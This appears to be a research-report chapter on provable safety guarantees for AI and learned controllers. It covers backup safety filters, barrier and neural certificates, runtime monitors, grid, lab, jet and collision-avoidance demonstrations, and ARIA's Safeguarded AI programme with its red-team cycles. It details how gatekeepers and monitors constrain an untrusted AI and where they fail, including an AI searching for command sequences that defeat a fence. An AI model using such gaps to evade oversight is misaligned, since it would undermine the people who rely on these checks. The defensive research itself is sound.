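Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, measured in simulation how much caution reduces a robot's performance. The robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller was designed to move the robot into a side pocket, or to keep it at the goal once it had arrived.

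One paper compared three methods that use a backup controller to keep an untrusted one within safe limits. Backup CBF changes each command to the nearest one that meets its safety conditions. Model predictive shielding accepts a command only if the backup could take over one step later. Gatekeeper accepts a command if the backup could safely take over at any point in the next ten seconds.

The third method left the main controller's commands unchanged 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached the goal. The figure was 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for Backup CBF, and under both the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. A check that considers only an immediate retreat does not account for a robot most of the way down the hallway, which may be too far from the pocket to turn back but close enough to the goal to finish safely.

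All three methods used the same backup and robot model, so the difference came from the switching rule alone. A milestone for this kind of system should therefore set a performance minimum as well as a safety limit. Otherwise, a team could reach the milestone with a robot that never leaves the pocket.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

The induction proof for the vessel was easy because one number describes its state. For a satellite or a power grid, engineers look for a function that reduces the whole state to one number and then reason about that number.

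A barrier function B is at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it can never go from non-negative to negative as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system never becomes unsafe. For the vessel, B(T) = 80 − T works, and the earlier induction proves the last condition. When time is continuous, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) requires that B never fall faster than α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B can then fall quickly while it is large but not at all when it is zero.

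A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a resting point. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes it as zero at that point, positive everywhere else in the region of interest, and decreasing along the system's path until the system comes to rest. For a vessel at temperature T that cools towards a room at 20 °C, V(T) = (T − 20)² has these properties. A car that settles in the middle of its lane might still hit a kerb on the way, so engineers often need a barrier function too.

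### Bounding the chance of failure

If engineers can't put a firm limit on a disturbance but know roughly how likely each size is, they can use a probabilistic certificate. This is a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises in expectation from one step to the next. The chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most the function's starting value. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a slightly more general form of this bound.

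Let p be the probability that the system becomes unsafe within a given number of steps, and suppose the system is stopped as soon as it does. The function's final value is then at least 1 with probability p and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected final value is at least p. That expected value cannot exceed the starting value, so p cannot either, no matter how many steps are allowed.

Suppose a vessel's temperature rises by one degree with probability 1/3 at each step and otherwise falls by one degree. The function 2^(T − 81) equals 1 at 81 °C, the first unsafe temperature. It doubles when the temperature rises and halves when it falls, so each step multiplies its expected value by 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. A vessel that starts at 71 °C, where the function equals 1/1,024, therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever reaching 81 °C.

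This guarantee is very sensitive to the model. If the true probability of a rise were 1/2, the function's expected value would grow by 25% per step, and the vessel would be certain to reach 81 eventually.

A weaker certificate can be enough for a limited period. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, a 2018 paper, lets the function's expected value rise by up to c per step. If the value starts at γ, the chance of failure within N steps is at most γ + cN. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the chance is at most 11% over 1,000 steps.

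### Training a neural network to be the proof

Finding a suitable function by hand takes expertise, and for complicated systems there may be no simple formula. Researchers now train neural networks to serve as these functions, called certificates, and then check them with separate software. The controller may also be a neural network, but the certificate can be much smaller.

Abate and colleagues demonstrated the method on a system with two variables, x and y, whose rates of change are −x + xy and −y. An obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function is x² + y², the squared distance from the resting point. It fails because it rises at a rate of 192 at x = 10 and y = 2, which makes that point a counterexample.

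In this method, a learner trains a network to meet the conditions at a sample of points. A solver then searches the whole region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the learner adds the point to its sample and trains again. If the solver proves there is none, the network is a valid certificate. For this system, within a circle of radius 100, the method found two counterexamples and succeeded on the third round.

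*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems with random disturbances. The researchers trained the controller and certificate together to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the system reaches a target without entering an unsafe region. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) then joined such controllers to perform longer tasks. Risks add up across stages, and five stages with a 99% guarantee each give only about 95% overall, so the researchers also proved a tighter bound for the individual stages.

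The approach also works for computer chips. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on random runs of a chip design and used a solver to check the resulting certificates. On 194 standard problems, with time limits of up to five hours, their prototype solved on average 11% more than the leading commercial tool. This early result is useful because chip companies already pay for such checks.

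### Why large systems are hard to check

The checker has to cover the entire region, not just the sample points. As with Omohundro's interval arithmetic, splitting the region into cells soon becomes impractical, because dividing each of six variables into 100 parts creates a trillion cells. Larger networks are also harder to check. Henzinger and colleagues used an existing tool to check certificates for a satellite whose state has six variables. The tool took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and about four minutes for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it had no answer after two hours.

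In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still describe scale as the central obstacle for systems with neural-network controllers. They report that the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and kinds of physics that autonomous machines need.

Monotone systems avoid the problem. In these systems, raising any variable or input never lowers the next state. The vessel is monotone because a hotter start never leads to a cooler result, so checking the hottest case with the largest disturbance covers all the others. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) used this property to certify a simulated network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes, with 13,666 queries to the simulator. On a different test system, neither of the two earlier methods they tried finished within 12 hours once there were three variables.

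The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it assumes monotonicity and the earlier ones do not. The theorem also requires that danger always come from having too much of something, such as heat or traffic, so it would not directly cover a vessel that also had to stay above 60 °C. The result is still important for provable-safety research because it shows that the number of variables is not always what makes a system hard to verify.

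### Checking certificates while the system runs

If a complete check takes too long, a monitor can check only the states that the system could reach soon. Henzinger and colleagues used such a monitor for the satellite. It looked up to 20 seconds ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands. For the certificate that the two-hour check had failed to verify, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. However, if the satellite is already near the edge of the safe region, the warning may come too late for the backup to keep it safe. The monitor also predicts future states from the same world model, so it may miss a disturbance that the model omits.

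Probabilistic certificates are harder to monitor because no single reading can disprove them. A one-degree rise in a vessel's temperature is normal whether the chance of a rise is 1/3 or 1/2. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) has the monitor place imaginary bets against the certificate. While the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can make money on average. A monitor that raises an alarm when it has multiplied its starting money by 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, which also underlies the certificates themselves.

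For the vessel, the monitor could keep a betting balance, multiplying it by 1.5 after each rise and by 0.75 after each fall. If the chance of a rise is 1/3, these bets break even on average. If the chance is 1/2, the balance typically grows by about 6% per reading and reaches 20 times its starting value after about 51 readings. But within those 51 readings, a vessel that started at 71 °C would have about a 16% chance of reaching 81 °C.

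The delays in the experiments were often much longer. In a simulated building that lost 12% more heat than in the model, the best monitor needed a median of 732 readings to detect the error. In another system, a controller that was 5% too weak violated the certificate's condition at every step, but each monitor detected this in fewer than half of the runs. These monitors can reveal a lasting error in the model, but they cannot reliably prevent the first accident.

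### Learning from failures

The vessel shows how these kinds of feedback can work together. After the alarm at 83 °C, the engineers widen the disturbance range in their model to 4 degrees in either direction and try the proof again. It fails at 80 °C, where the backup could let the temperature rise to 80 − 3 + 4 = 81. Because the proof fails, they need to install stronger cooling before they run another batch. Because the range is wider, they also need to lower the limit in the rule from 79 to 76.

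Some failed proofs are less informative. The function x² + y² failed as a certificate for a stable system, so a counterexample to a certificate doesn't show that the system is dangerous. A solver timeout is even less informative, because engineers don't know whether to change the controller, the certificate or the solver.

It also helps to record the gatekeeper's refusals of actions that would have been safe. For example, it refuses +5 at 76 °C even when the disturbance turns out to be −1 and the vessel would have reached only 80. If there are many such refusals, the engineers could narrow the assumed disturbance range, but even 1,000 independent readings within the new range are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disturbance outside it about once every 330 steps. Insulating the vessel would be a better way to recover the lost performance, because it would reduce the disturbances themselves.

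## What has been shown on power grids, in laboratories and on vehicles?

A power grid has limits on every voltage, generator and line, whereas the vessel in the earlier examples has one temperature and one limit. Relieving one line on a grid can also overload another. Laboratories and vehicles have hazards that are harder to measure. Researchers have tried safeguards and proofs in all three settings, but mostly in simulation. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that real-world validation was persistently limited. One exception is a series of fighter jet flights.

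### Neural networks that plan a grid's power flows

Grid operators must regularly decide how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line or pushing a voltage out of range. The exact calculation is slow. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks to approximate it on simulated grids with 57 to 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Their fastest networks, which predict the voltage at every bus, were between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver.

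The researchers then used a verifier to bound the worst mistake each network could make when every load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. For the largest grid, voltages missed their permitted range by at most 5% of the nominal voltage across 5,000 test cases, but the verifier could guarantee only that they would never miss it by more than 35%. Operators usually keep voltages within about 10% of nominal, so this guarantee is too weak to rely on. The true worst case may be below 35%, because the verifier uses approximations and had limited time.

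The researchers trained two versions of the network for the 57-bus grid. Neither overloaded a line in any of the 5,000 tests, but verification showed a difference between them. The verifier could not rule out severe overloads for the version with ordinary training. It proved that the solutions of the other version, which was trained to reduce the verifier's bound as well as its own errors, never overload a line.

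This proof covers the line currents calculated from the predicted voltages, but those voltages correspond to a slightly different demand from the real one. The average mismatch at individual loads was under 2% on the 57-bus grid but about 15% on the 793-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues warn that such mismatches could still cause violations or leave some customers without power. On the 793-bus grid, the largest, training for better guarantees raised the mismatch from about 10% to 15% and lengthened training from 20 hours to 28.

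A guarantee matters most for quantities that nobody sets directly. If a neural network sets a generator's output too high, simple software can cap it. Voltages and line currents depend on everything connected to the grid, so no one can cap them individually.

Models of national transmission networks often have thousands of buses, several times as many as the largest grid in this study. The network of 13,659 oscillators that Alavi and colleagues certified is closer in size, but their method requires that only high values be dangerous, and a grid's voltage can also be too low. The neural networks that Giraud and colleagues verified take only demand as input, so the bounds apply to one fixed layout of lines and do not cover a line failure. They also omit limits on how quickly generators can change their output, and describe a grid in a steady state, not in the seconds after a fault.

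### A learning controller with a shield

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested line failures. A learning controller chose which lines to disconnect, and a shield simulated each choice one step ahead. If the simulation predicted that any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield overrode the choice and took no action.

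After a forced line failure on a 14-bus grid, the unshielded controller lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps. A shielded one lasted 158, but its peak line loading still averaged 114% of the limit. An action predicted to be safe for the next step can still leave no safe action at the step after, and doing nothing is a poor backup when a line is already overloaded. A controller with a different structure, combined with the shield, lasted all 200 steps and peaked at 85%.

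On a larger grid, which Malik gives as 118 buses, even the simple unshielded controller lasted all 200 steps, so that test doesn't show that the shield prevented failures. The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the test, so the experiment could not reveal differences between the shield's model and a real grid. The paper is a rough draft that still contains an instruction to replace its figures. Its results provide weak evidence for shielding but don't support a guarantee.

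### Limits on laboratory equipment

In an automated laboratory, software plans experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety system for laboratories where an AI does the planning. Engineers would write mathematical conditions that limit temperature, pressure, robot positions and combinations of chemicals. Barrier functions, like those for the vessel, would correct the AI's commands only as much as necessary to keep the laboratory within those limits.

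The paper also covers what can change between the check and the end of a command. Under its protocol, the system would record a request, reserve the equipment and measure its state, simulate the operation, test the result against the limits, carry out the operation under continuous monitoring and confirm the final state. For example, reserving the equipment stops another process from filling a flask after the system has checked that it is empty.

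Barrier functions guarantee safety only if the controls have enough influence over the dangerous quantity. Some reactions release heat faster as they get hotter. Once such a reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, no command to the cooler can bring it back under control, so the model must determine beforehand how much of each chemical the robot can safely add. *Safe-SDL* illustrates its ideas with existing laboratory software, but it does not report a laboratory running under the complete system.

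*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) builds on this proposal. Its design checks container volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility in a simulation before a robot acts. Each check covers an individual plan, and its reliability is limited by how accurately the simulator models the chemistry.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs experiments on a physical robot under ordinary engineering limits. The robot cannot start until a technician has completed the setup, and it runs only one series of experiments at a time. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system stops and waits for a person, and restarting the server does not clear the count. These rules are short and precise, so with the AI tools of late 2026 it should take little effort to prove that no sequence of remote commands can bypass them.

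Most laboratory rules exist only in manuals and safety sheets. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate these rules into runtime monitors. For example, the rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite becomes a check on what the receiving container already holds, and the monitor blocks the robot from combining the two.

In a simulated laboratory, with rules from sources that the translator had not seen in training, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8%. Yang and colleagues report this as a reduction from 39.5%, which was the rate with an untrained version of the same translator rather than with the monitors switched off. The trained translator reproduced the human annotators' exact condition for only 23% of rules. Some of its other conditions may have had the same meaning as the annotators', but a monitor that correctly enforces a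 wrong condition can still allow an accident.

No clear example has emerged of a physical laboratory running under formally verified limits. This is surprising because limits on heat and movement are among the easiest safety requirements to state, and much laboratory equipment is small and cheap.

### Judging what an experiment produces

Keeping laboratory equipment within set limits doesn't ensure that an experiment's product is safe, because growing a harmful microbe can involve the same temperature, containers and robot movements as growing a harmless one. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to describe a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes "without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research". Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is known for work on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.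 Such a gene might help control a disease or damage an ecosystem. To distinguish these outcomes, the specification would have to include a model of the ecosystem and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

Omohundro proposes that DNA synthesizers make only sequences on a biosafety board's list. The board judges which sequences are safe, so that judgement does not have to be expressed mathematically. The specification is simple because a computer can compare two sequences exactly, but it is difficult to rule out every way around the check, including tampering with the machine.

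Omohundro's list works well for a factory that makes the same few products. It works less well for research, which often means making a sequence that nobody has made before. If the board takes two weeks to review each new design, a scientist who needs ten rounds of changes will wait 20 weeks. The guarantee also does not cover what people do with an approved sequence after it leaves the machine. The list therefore does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's challenge for open-ended research, although it could still make one important machine much safer.

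### A fighter jet that stayed behind an invisible fence

The strongest recent physical demonstration used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights in September 2024 in which a human pilot tried to exceed the aircraft's limits. The system being tested, Guardrails, had to keep the jet on one side of a virtual fence, between a minimum and a maximum altitude, and within a g-force (the load on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of normal gravity) of 0.2 to 4 g.

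Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if the jet began its backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. If the turn would keep the jet within its limits, the present position is recoverable. The system blends the pilot's command with the backup's rather than switching abruptly between them. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the share falls as the margin grows. The pilot has almost complete control when the margin is large, and the backup has full control when h reaches zero.

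The jet stayed behind the fence and within its altitude limits in these tests, even when the pilot repeatedly steered towards the boundary. The system completed all 14 planned test points. However, the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than the one modelled. Near the altitude limits, the jet moved gently up and down as control passed back and forth, and near the minimum altitude the system intervened earlier than necessary.

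Singletary and colleagues had limited the g-force by capping the commanded value, without constructing a safe region. A cap cannot keep an aircraft from crossing a fence, because a fast aircraft has to begin turning well before it gets there. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is gravitational acceleration. A jet flying straight at the fence at 200 metres per second, turning at a 60-degree bank, must therefore start its turn at least 2.4 km away, approximately. At 250 metres per second, it needs about 3.7 km. A warning line fixed at 3 km would be too late at 250 metres per second and earlier than necessary at 200.

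The limits also interact. During one test, the jet banked to 75 degrees to avoid the fence. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. If the limit had been 3 g, the jet could not have turned that tightly without losing altitude. Ordinary engineering could enforce each limit separately, but the prediction showed whether the jet could meet the fence and altitude limits together.

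The model treated the jet as a point, ignored wind and did not track changes in airspeed. Some tests produced rapid losses of speed, which the limits did not cover. This is a gap in the specification as well as the model, because an aircraft can become slow enough to stall while still behind the fence.

The X-62A can fly under an AI pilot, but a human gave the commands in these tests. The blending formula does not depend on who gives them, so the result is encouraging for learning controllers. An untrusted AI would still be a harder test, because a test pilot can try only a few command sequences in an afternoon, while an AI could search millions in simulation for one in which wind or lost airspeed matters.

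### Neural networks that advise on collisions

A collision-avoidance system directs an aircraft which way to turn, climb or descend when another comes too close. For ACAS X, a new family of these systems, engineers calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations. The resulting tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore compressed such tables into small neural networks, which can make mistakes that the tables do not.

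In 2017, the solver Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones. These networks became a standard test for verification tools. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites papers from 2019 and 2020 that applied verification to other neural collision-avoidance systems, including one for small drones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the original 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, and 186 checks. The checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each, which limits the whole set to six hours.

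Most of these checks cover a single piece of advice, not a whole encounter between two aircraft. A network might give acceptable advice at every moment and still alternate between left and right until the aircraft collide. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE that addresses this problem. Researchers first prove that a set of rules keeps the aircraft apart indefinitely, then verify that the network always obeys those rules. Any network that passes has the same guarantee. The method's developers have demonstrated it on collision-avoidance benchmarks.

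*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same approach to cars on a straight highway. The proof holds for any length of time and allows the speeds of other cars to vary, as well as reaction time and braking power within stated bounds. An engineer could therefore reuse it for a car with weaker brakes by changing a number. The model does not include junctions, pedestrians or bends.

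Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They compared the neural network with the original table at every entry and stored a correction wherever the two disagreed. During operation, the system looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none. The networks in their best designs matched at least 97% of the table's entries, and the combined system matched all of them. It needed almost a thousand times less storage than the table for horizontal advice, and over ten times less for vertical advice.

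This guarantee covers only the listed situations, not the points between them. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions, but only with the speeds of both aircraft fixed. Christensen and colleagues used simplified open-source systems, and they estimate that the tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger. They also treat the original table as correct, so any bad advice in it would remain. Still, the guarantee covers every listed situation, whereas testing only a sample could miss an error that turns one aircraft towards another.

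### Comparing the three domains

The table compares how suitable each domain is for early tests of a guarantee.

| | Power grids | Laboratories | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Very fast in simulation, but dangerous conditions on a real grid are rare | Minutes for heating or robot movements, days or longer for many biological experiments | Minutes once a vehicle is moving, though a jet needs long preparation |
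| Cost of failure | A blackout can affect millions of people | Often a broken flask or robot, but potentially an epidemic | A damaged drone, or the loss of an aircraft and its crew |
| Quality of models | Good for the physics of power flow, weaker for faults and unusual demand | Good for heat and movement, often poor for new reactions and organisms | Good for simple movement, weaker for wind, worn parts and other drivers |
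| Access for outside testers | Easy for simulated grids, very limited for real ones | Easy for cheap equipment, restricted for dangerous materials | Easy for small drones and public neural networks, restricted for military aircraft |

Grids have the best public simulations and an obvious practical use, but their operators have good reason to refuse test attacks on live systems. A simulated grid can show whether a proof covers more cases than testing and how much it reduces performance, but it reveals little about the model gap because it can't show whether the simulator omits something important.

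Small laboratory equipment and drones are better for studying that gap because they are cheap to replace if they break. In a test before the jet flights, a small drone was flying at over 100 km/h when an earlier version of Guardrails stopped it short of a virtual fence. Organisers could turn this into a milestone by publishing the drone's code and model, stating the highest wind speed that the proof covers, and letting outsiders use any AI to try to steer the drone across the fence. If it crossed in wind no stronger than the stated limit, the guarantee would have failed, and the flight record could show which assumption was wrong.

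## What became of the UK programme that planned such demonstrations?

In 2024 ARIA, the British agency behind Dalrymple's plan, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. ARIA hoped the programme would end with an AI system running part of some critical infrastructure under mathematical safety guarantees. By December 2026 it had dropped that demonstration and was paying teams to build verified security software. Because ARIA published its aims in advance and explained why it changed them, the programme is a useful record of what happens to milestones when technology changes quickly.

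### The plan of 2024

ARIA wanted to build a gatekeeper in the broad sense, an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models and specifications, and a platform for checking proofs. A machine-learning team would use the best available AI to help experts model complicated real systems and to train controllers that a computer could verify. Application teams would then deploy a safeguarded system in what ARIA called "a critical cyber-physical operating context".

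The application work had two phases. In the first, teams would find out what customers needed, which could include gathering data and designing tests for controllers, according to the official notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. ARIA expected two to four teams to reach the second phase and get much more money to apply the programme's tools.

These demonstrations had to answer the sceptical claim that "guaranteed safe AI will provide no additional economic value beyond mainstream AI", as worded in Funds for Companies' repost of the call. The claim could turn out false for a power grid, for example. Suppose operators can't rule out that an ordinary AI would cause a blackout, so they only let it advise them, and a person has to approve every change. They might let an AI with a proven safety bound act by itself, and save money by adjusting the grid more often. A fair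 test would compare those savings with what the best AI without a guarantee could save.

ARIA also hoped to change opinion. Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, said in a launch statement that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety" (ARIA, 2024). Ammann later summarised the plan as using successful demonstrations to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable gatekeepers.

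The first call offered £3.5 million for theory. A later call offered £14.2 million for the software platform, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. The table shows what became of each part.

| Part of the programme | Planned or actual size | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools | £3.5 million and £14.2 million in two early calls | Continuing, with £18 million moved from machine learning |
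| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled before ARIA awarded the grant |
| Applications, first phase | Nine teams | Kept their funding to the planned end dates |
| Applications, second phase | Two to four groups | Never opened |
| Cybersecurity, added in 2026 | £22 million for eight projects | Under way, with no published results |

### What the first-phase teams produced

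Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible fields.

SAILS, the team that ARIA features on its programme page, chose to work on the supply of medicines. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, run a start-up called HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described, and picked the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

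The interviews were a sensible start, since no proof can establish what users want. The models allow a further check, because someone could run them on last year's orders to see whether they predict the shortages that occurred. A prototype could show whether an AI planner beats the company's present one. But only a system in daily use would face events its builders left out, such as a closed port or a bankrupt supplier. SAILS has produced interviews and models, and ARIA describes the products as work in progress. ARIA also says the team "validated" its chosen applications, which is a judgement about where AI would be useful and doesn't mean that anyone checked the models against real deliveries.

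The first phase was preparation in every field. A project on energy or clinical trials could do everything ARIA asked and produce only a dataset, a list of requirements and a set of tests. ARIA has not reported that any of the nine teams put a system into live operation. The first phase could therefore do little to test the claim about economic value, which ARIA had left for the second phase.

### Cancelling the machine-learning grant

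For the machine-learning work, ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then offered an £18 million grant, almost a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation. ARIA set the deadline for 1 October 2025.

Dalrymple described what happened next in a November 2025 interview with ARIA. Close to the deadline, he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he agreed quickly, and so did the chief executive.

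His reason was that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable if ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities "by default". ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that any AI model could use.

Part of this forecast has come true. A year later, Anthropic reported security proofs for 123 libraries by Claude, a general-purpose model that was doing much of the proof-writing a specialised one might have done. The forecast is less certain for the other half of the cancelled team's job, which was to help experts model complicated physical and social systems. Modelling a supply chain, for example, largely means choosing the right concepts, which the AI agents in the xv6 project did badly.

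### Why the physical demonstrations went too

In 2026 ARIA announced that it would not open the second application phase. It let the nine existing projects run to their scheduled ends and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, became its director.

ARIA's reason was that events had falsified one of its hypotheses, which is an unusual reason for a funder to give. It had thought that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". In that case, a gatekeeper could have offered a much safer way to use such AI. A grid operator, for example, would receive schedules with proofs attached, and nobody could chat with the AI to get help with a weapon. Once anyone can chat with a comparable model, a gatekeeper on the grid still protects the grid from the AI's mistakes,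 but it no longer keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals.

This is a good argument that a demonstration would now achieve less, but it is irrelevant to whether the demonstration would have worked. The same is true of Ammann's second reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme should focus on making society more resilient.

Dalrymple's preference for information technology is more relevant to research method. He now expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and "feedback loops in information technology are much faster". He is plainly right about the fields ARIA had chosen. An agent can find out within minutes that a proof has failed, whereas a medicine shortage may take months to appear and a clinical trial can take years. ARIA had looked for physical applications with large economic value, and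 those tend to be slow. But a small drone or a heated vessel also gives feedback in minutes, so the speed of feedback is a weaker reason for giving up physical tests altogether.

Cybersecurity was also more urgent. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that bug-finding AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must then install each fix on old systems that they can't easily switch off. If a proof ruled out a whole class of bugs in a piece of software, defenders would no longer have to patch those bugs before attackers exploited them.

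At the time of the interview, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power stations, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data they used to send over dedicated wires. His precedent was the HACMS programme, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. A power grid could still benefit from this plan, but the proof would cover only the messages that reach the grid's computers, not the flow of electricity.

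### The plan of May 2026

Ammann's revised plan has two parts, tools and applications. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents build proofs together. In one proposed design, agents share a database that can reject any new claim without a valid proof, so they can use each other's results without trusting each other. The plan also still aims for a common language for describing software, physical processes and random events. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including one led by Alessandro Abate and one by Mirco Giacobbe, whose neural certificates appeared earlier. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists both projects as active.

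Ammann proposes to measure progress in the applications by scope and scale. Scope is the kind of system that researchers can model and verify. Moving from a login program to a heated tank would increase scope, because the tank has continuous temperatures and unpredictable disturbances. Scale is how close the verified system comes to real use. A proof that engineers keep valid while a whole plant changes is larger in scale than a proof about one tank in a workshop.

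These are sensible directions, but neither has a numerical target. Ammann intends to recalibrate "what counts as the new ambitious frontier" as AI improves. That should keep the projects from becoming trivial, but it also makes failure hard to recognise, because outsiders cannot say in advance what the programme must achieve by the time it ends in late 2027.

Physical systems remain in the plan as a later possibility. Ammann still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combined system, and lists energy, transport and medical devices among its applications.

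### One group builds, another attacks

ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, published on 20 May 2026, offered £20 million. ARIA planned for three to six "blue teams", with £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify security software, and for one independent "red team" to attack it.

Work proceeds in eight-week cycles. A blue team states its specification and the attackers it has in mind, then spends six weeks building and proving. The red team, which can watch from the start, then has one week to try to break the system. It must report what it tried, in enough detail for others to repeat any successful attack. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and chooses its next target with ARIA.

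One of ARIA's example targets is software that manages a private network built on WireGuard. When an employee leaves a company, the software must remove their laptop from the network everywhere, including on machines that still hold an old list of permitted devices. The proof would show that no device can ever learn about or reach a machine it is not authorised to access, even as the company adds devices, changes keys and revokes permissions. It would assume that WireGuard's encrypted connections work and that the company has identified its employees correctly. The proof would therefore not rule out a stranger getting in if a caller tricked the help desk into registering the stranger's laptop.

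Another example is SSH, a protocol that administrators use to control servers remotely. A team could begin with the code that reads incoming messages and checks users' credentials, and work up to a complete replacement server. Each stage would be useful by itself, and outsiders could see how far the team had got.

ARIA argues that such targets suit proof because a purely digital attacker can only send bits to a machine. If engineers specify everything the machine may do in response, and prove that it never does anything else, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. The call excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks. By the estimate ARIA uses, the attacks it does cover cause 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so stopping all of them would still leave most of the cost to other defences.

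This is the best-designed feedback loop in the programme's history. The red team looks for faults in the specification and assumptions as well as the code, and the builders hear about them within weeks. Its weakness is that the attack is short. The HACMS attackers had six weeks with a finished vehicle, whereas this red team has one week for several systems at once, although it can prepare while the blue teams build and is expected to use AI.

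By December 2026 ARIA had announced eight projects worth £22 million in total. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's announcement did not name the teams, but Keystone, the project on separating customers' data when they share an AI model, is probably one of them. ARIA had planned for the red team to handle three to five blue teams at a time, so if most of the eight are blue teams, the red team's schedule for the week will be tight.

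The first cycle was due to start on 1 September. On that schedule the red team would have finished its first attacks by about 20 October, and ARIA would hold its interim review around February 2027. No attack results were public in early December. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the next cut-off for new blue teams, so some teams may start much later than others.

ARIA will judge the teams on the realism of their assumptions, the strength of their proofs, how well the systems survive attack and whether anyone is likely to adopt them. The call sets no pass mark for any of these. A team that misses a hard target can also move to an easier one eight weeks later, which helps teams learn but makes progress harder to measure. ARIA already requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. If it also published each target at the start of a cycle and each attack report at the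 end, every cycle would contain a milestone, with very little extra work.

### Good judgement or an abandoned test?

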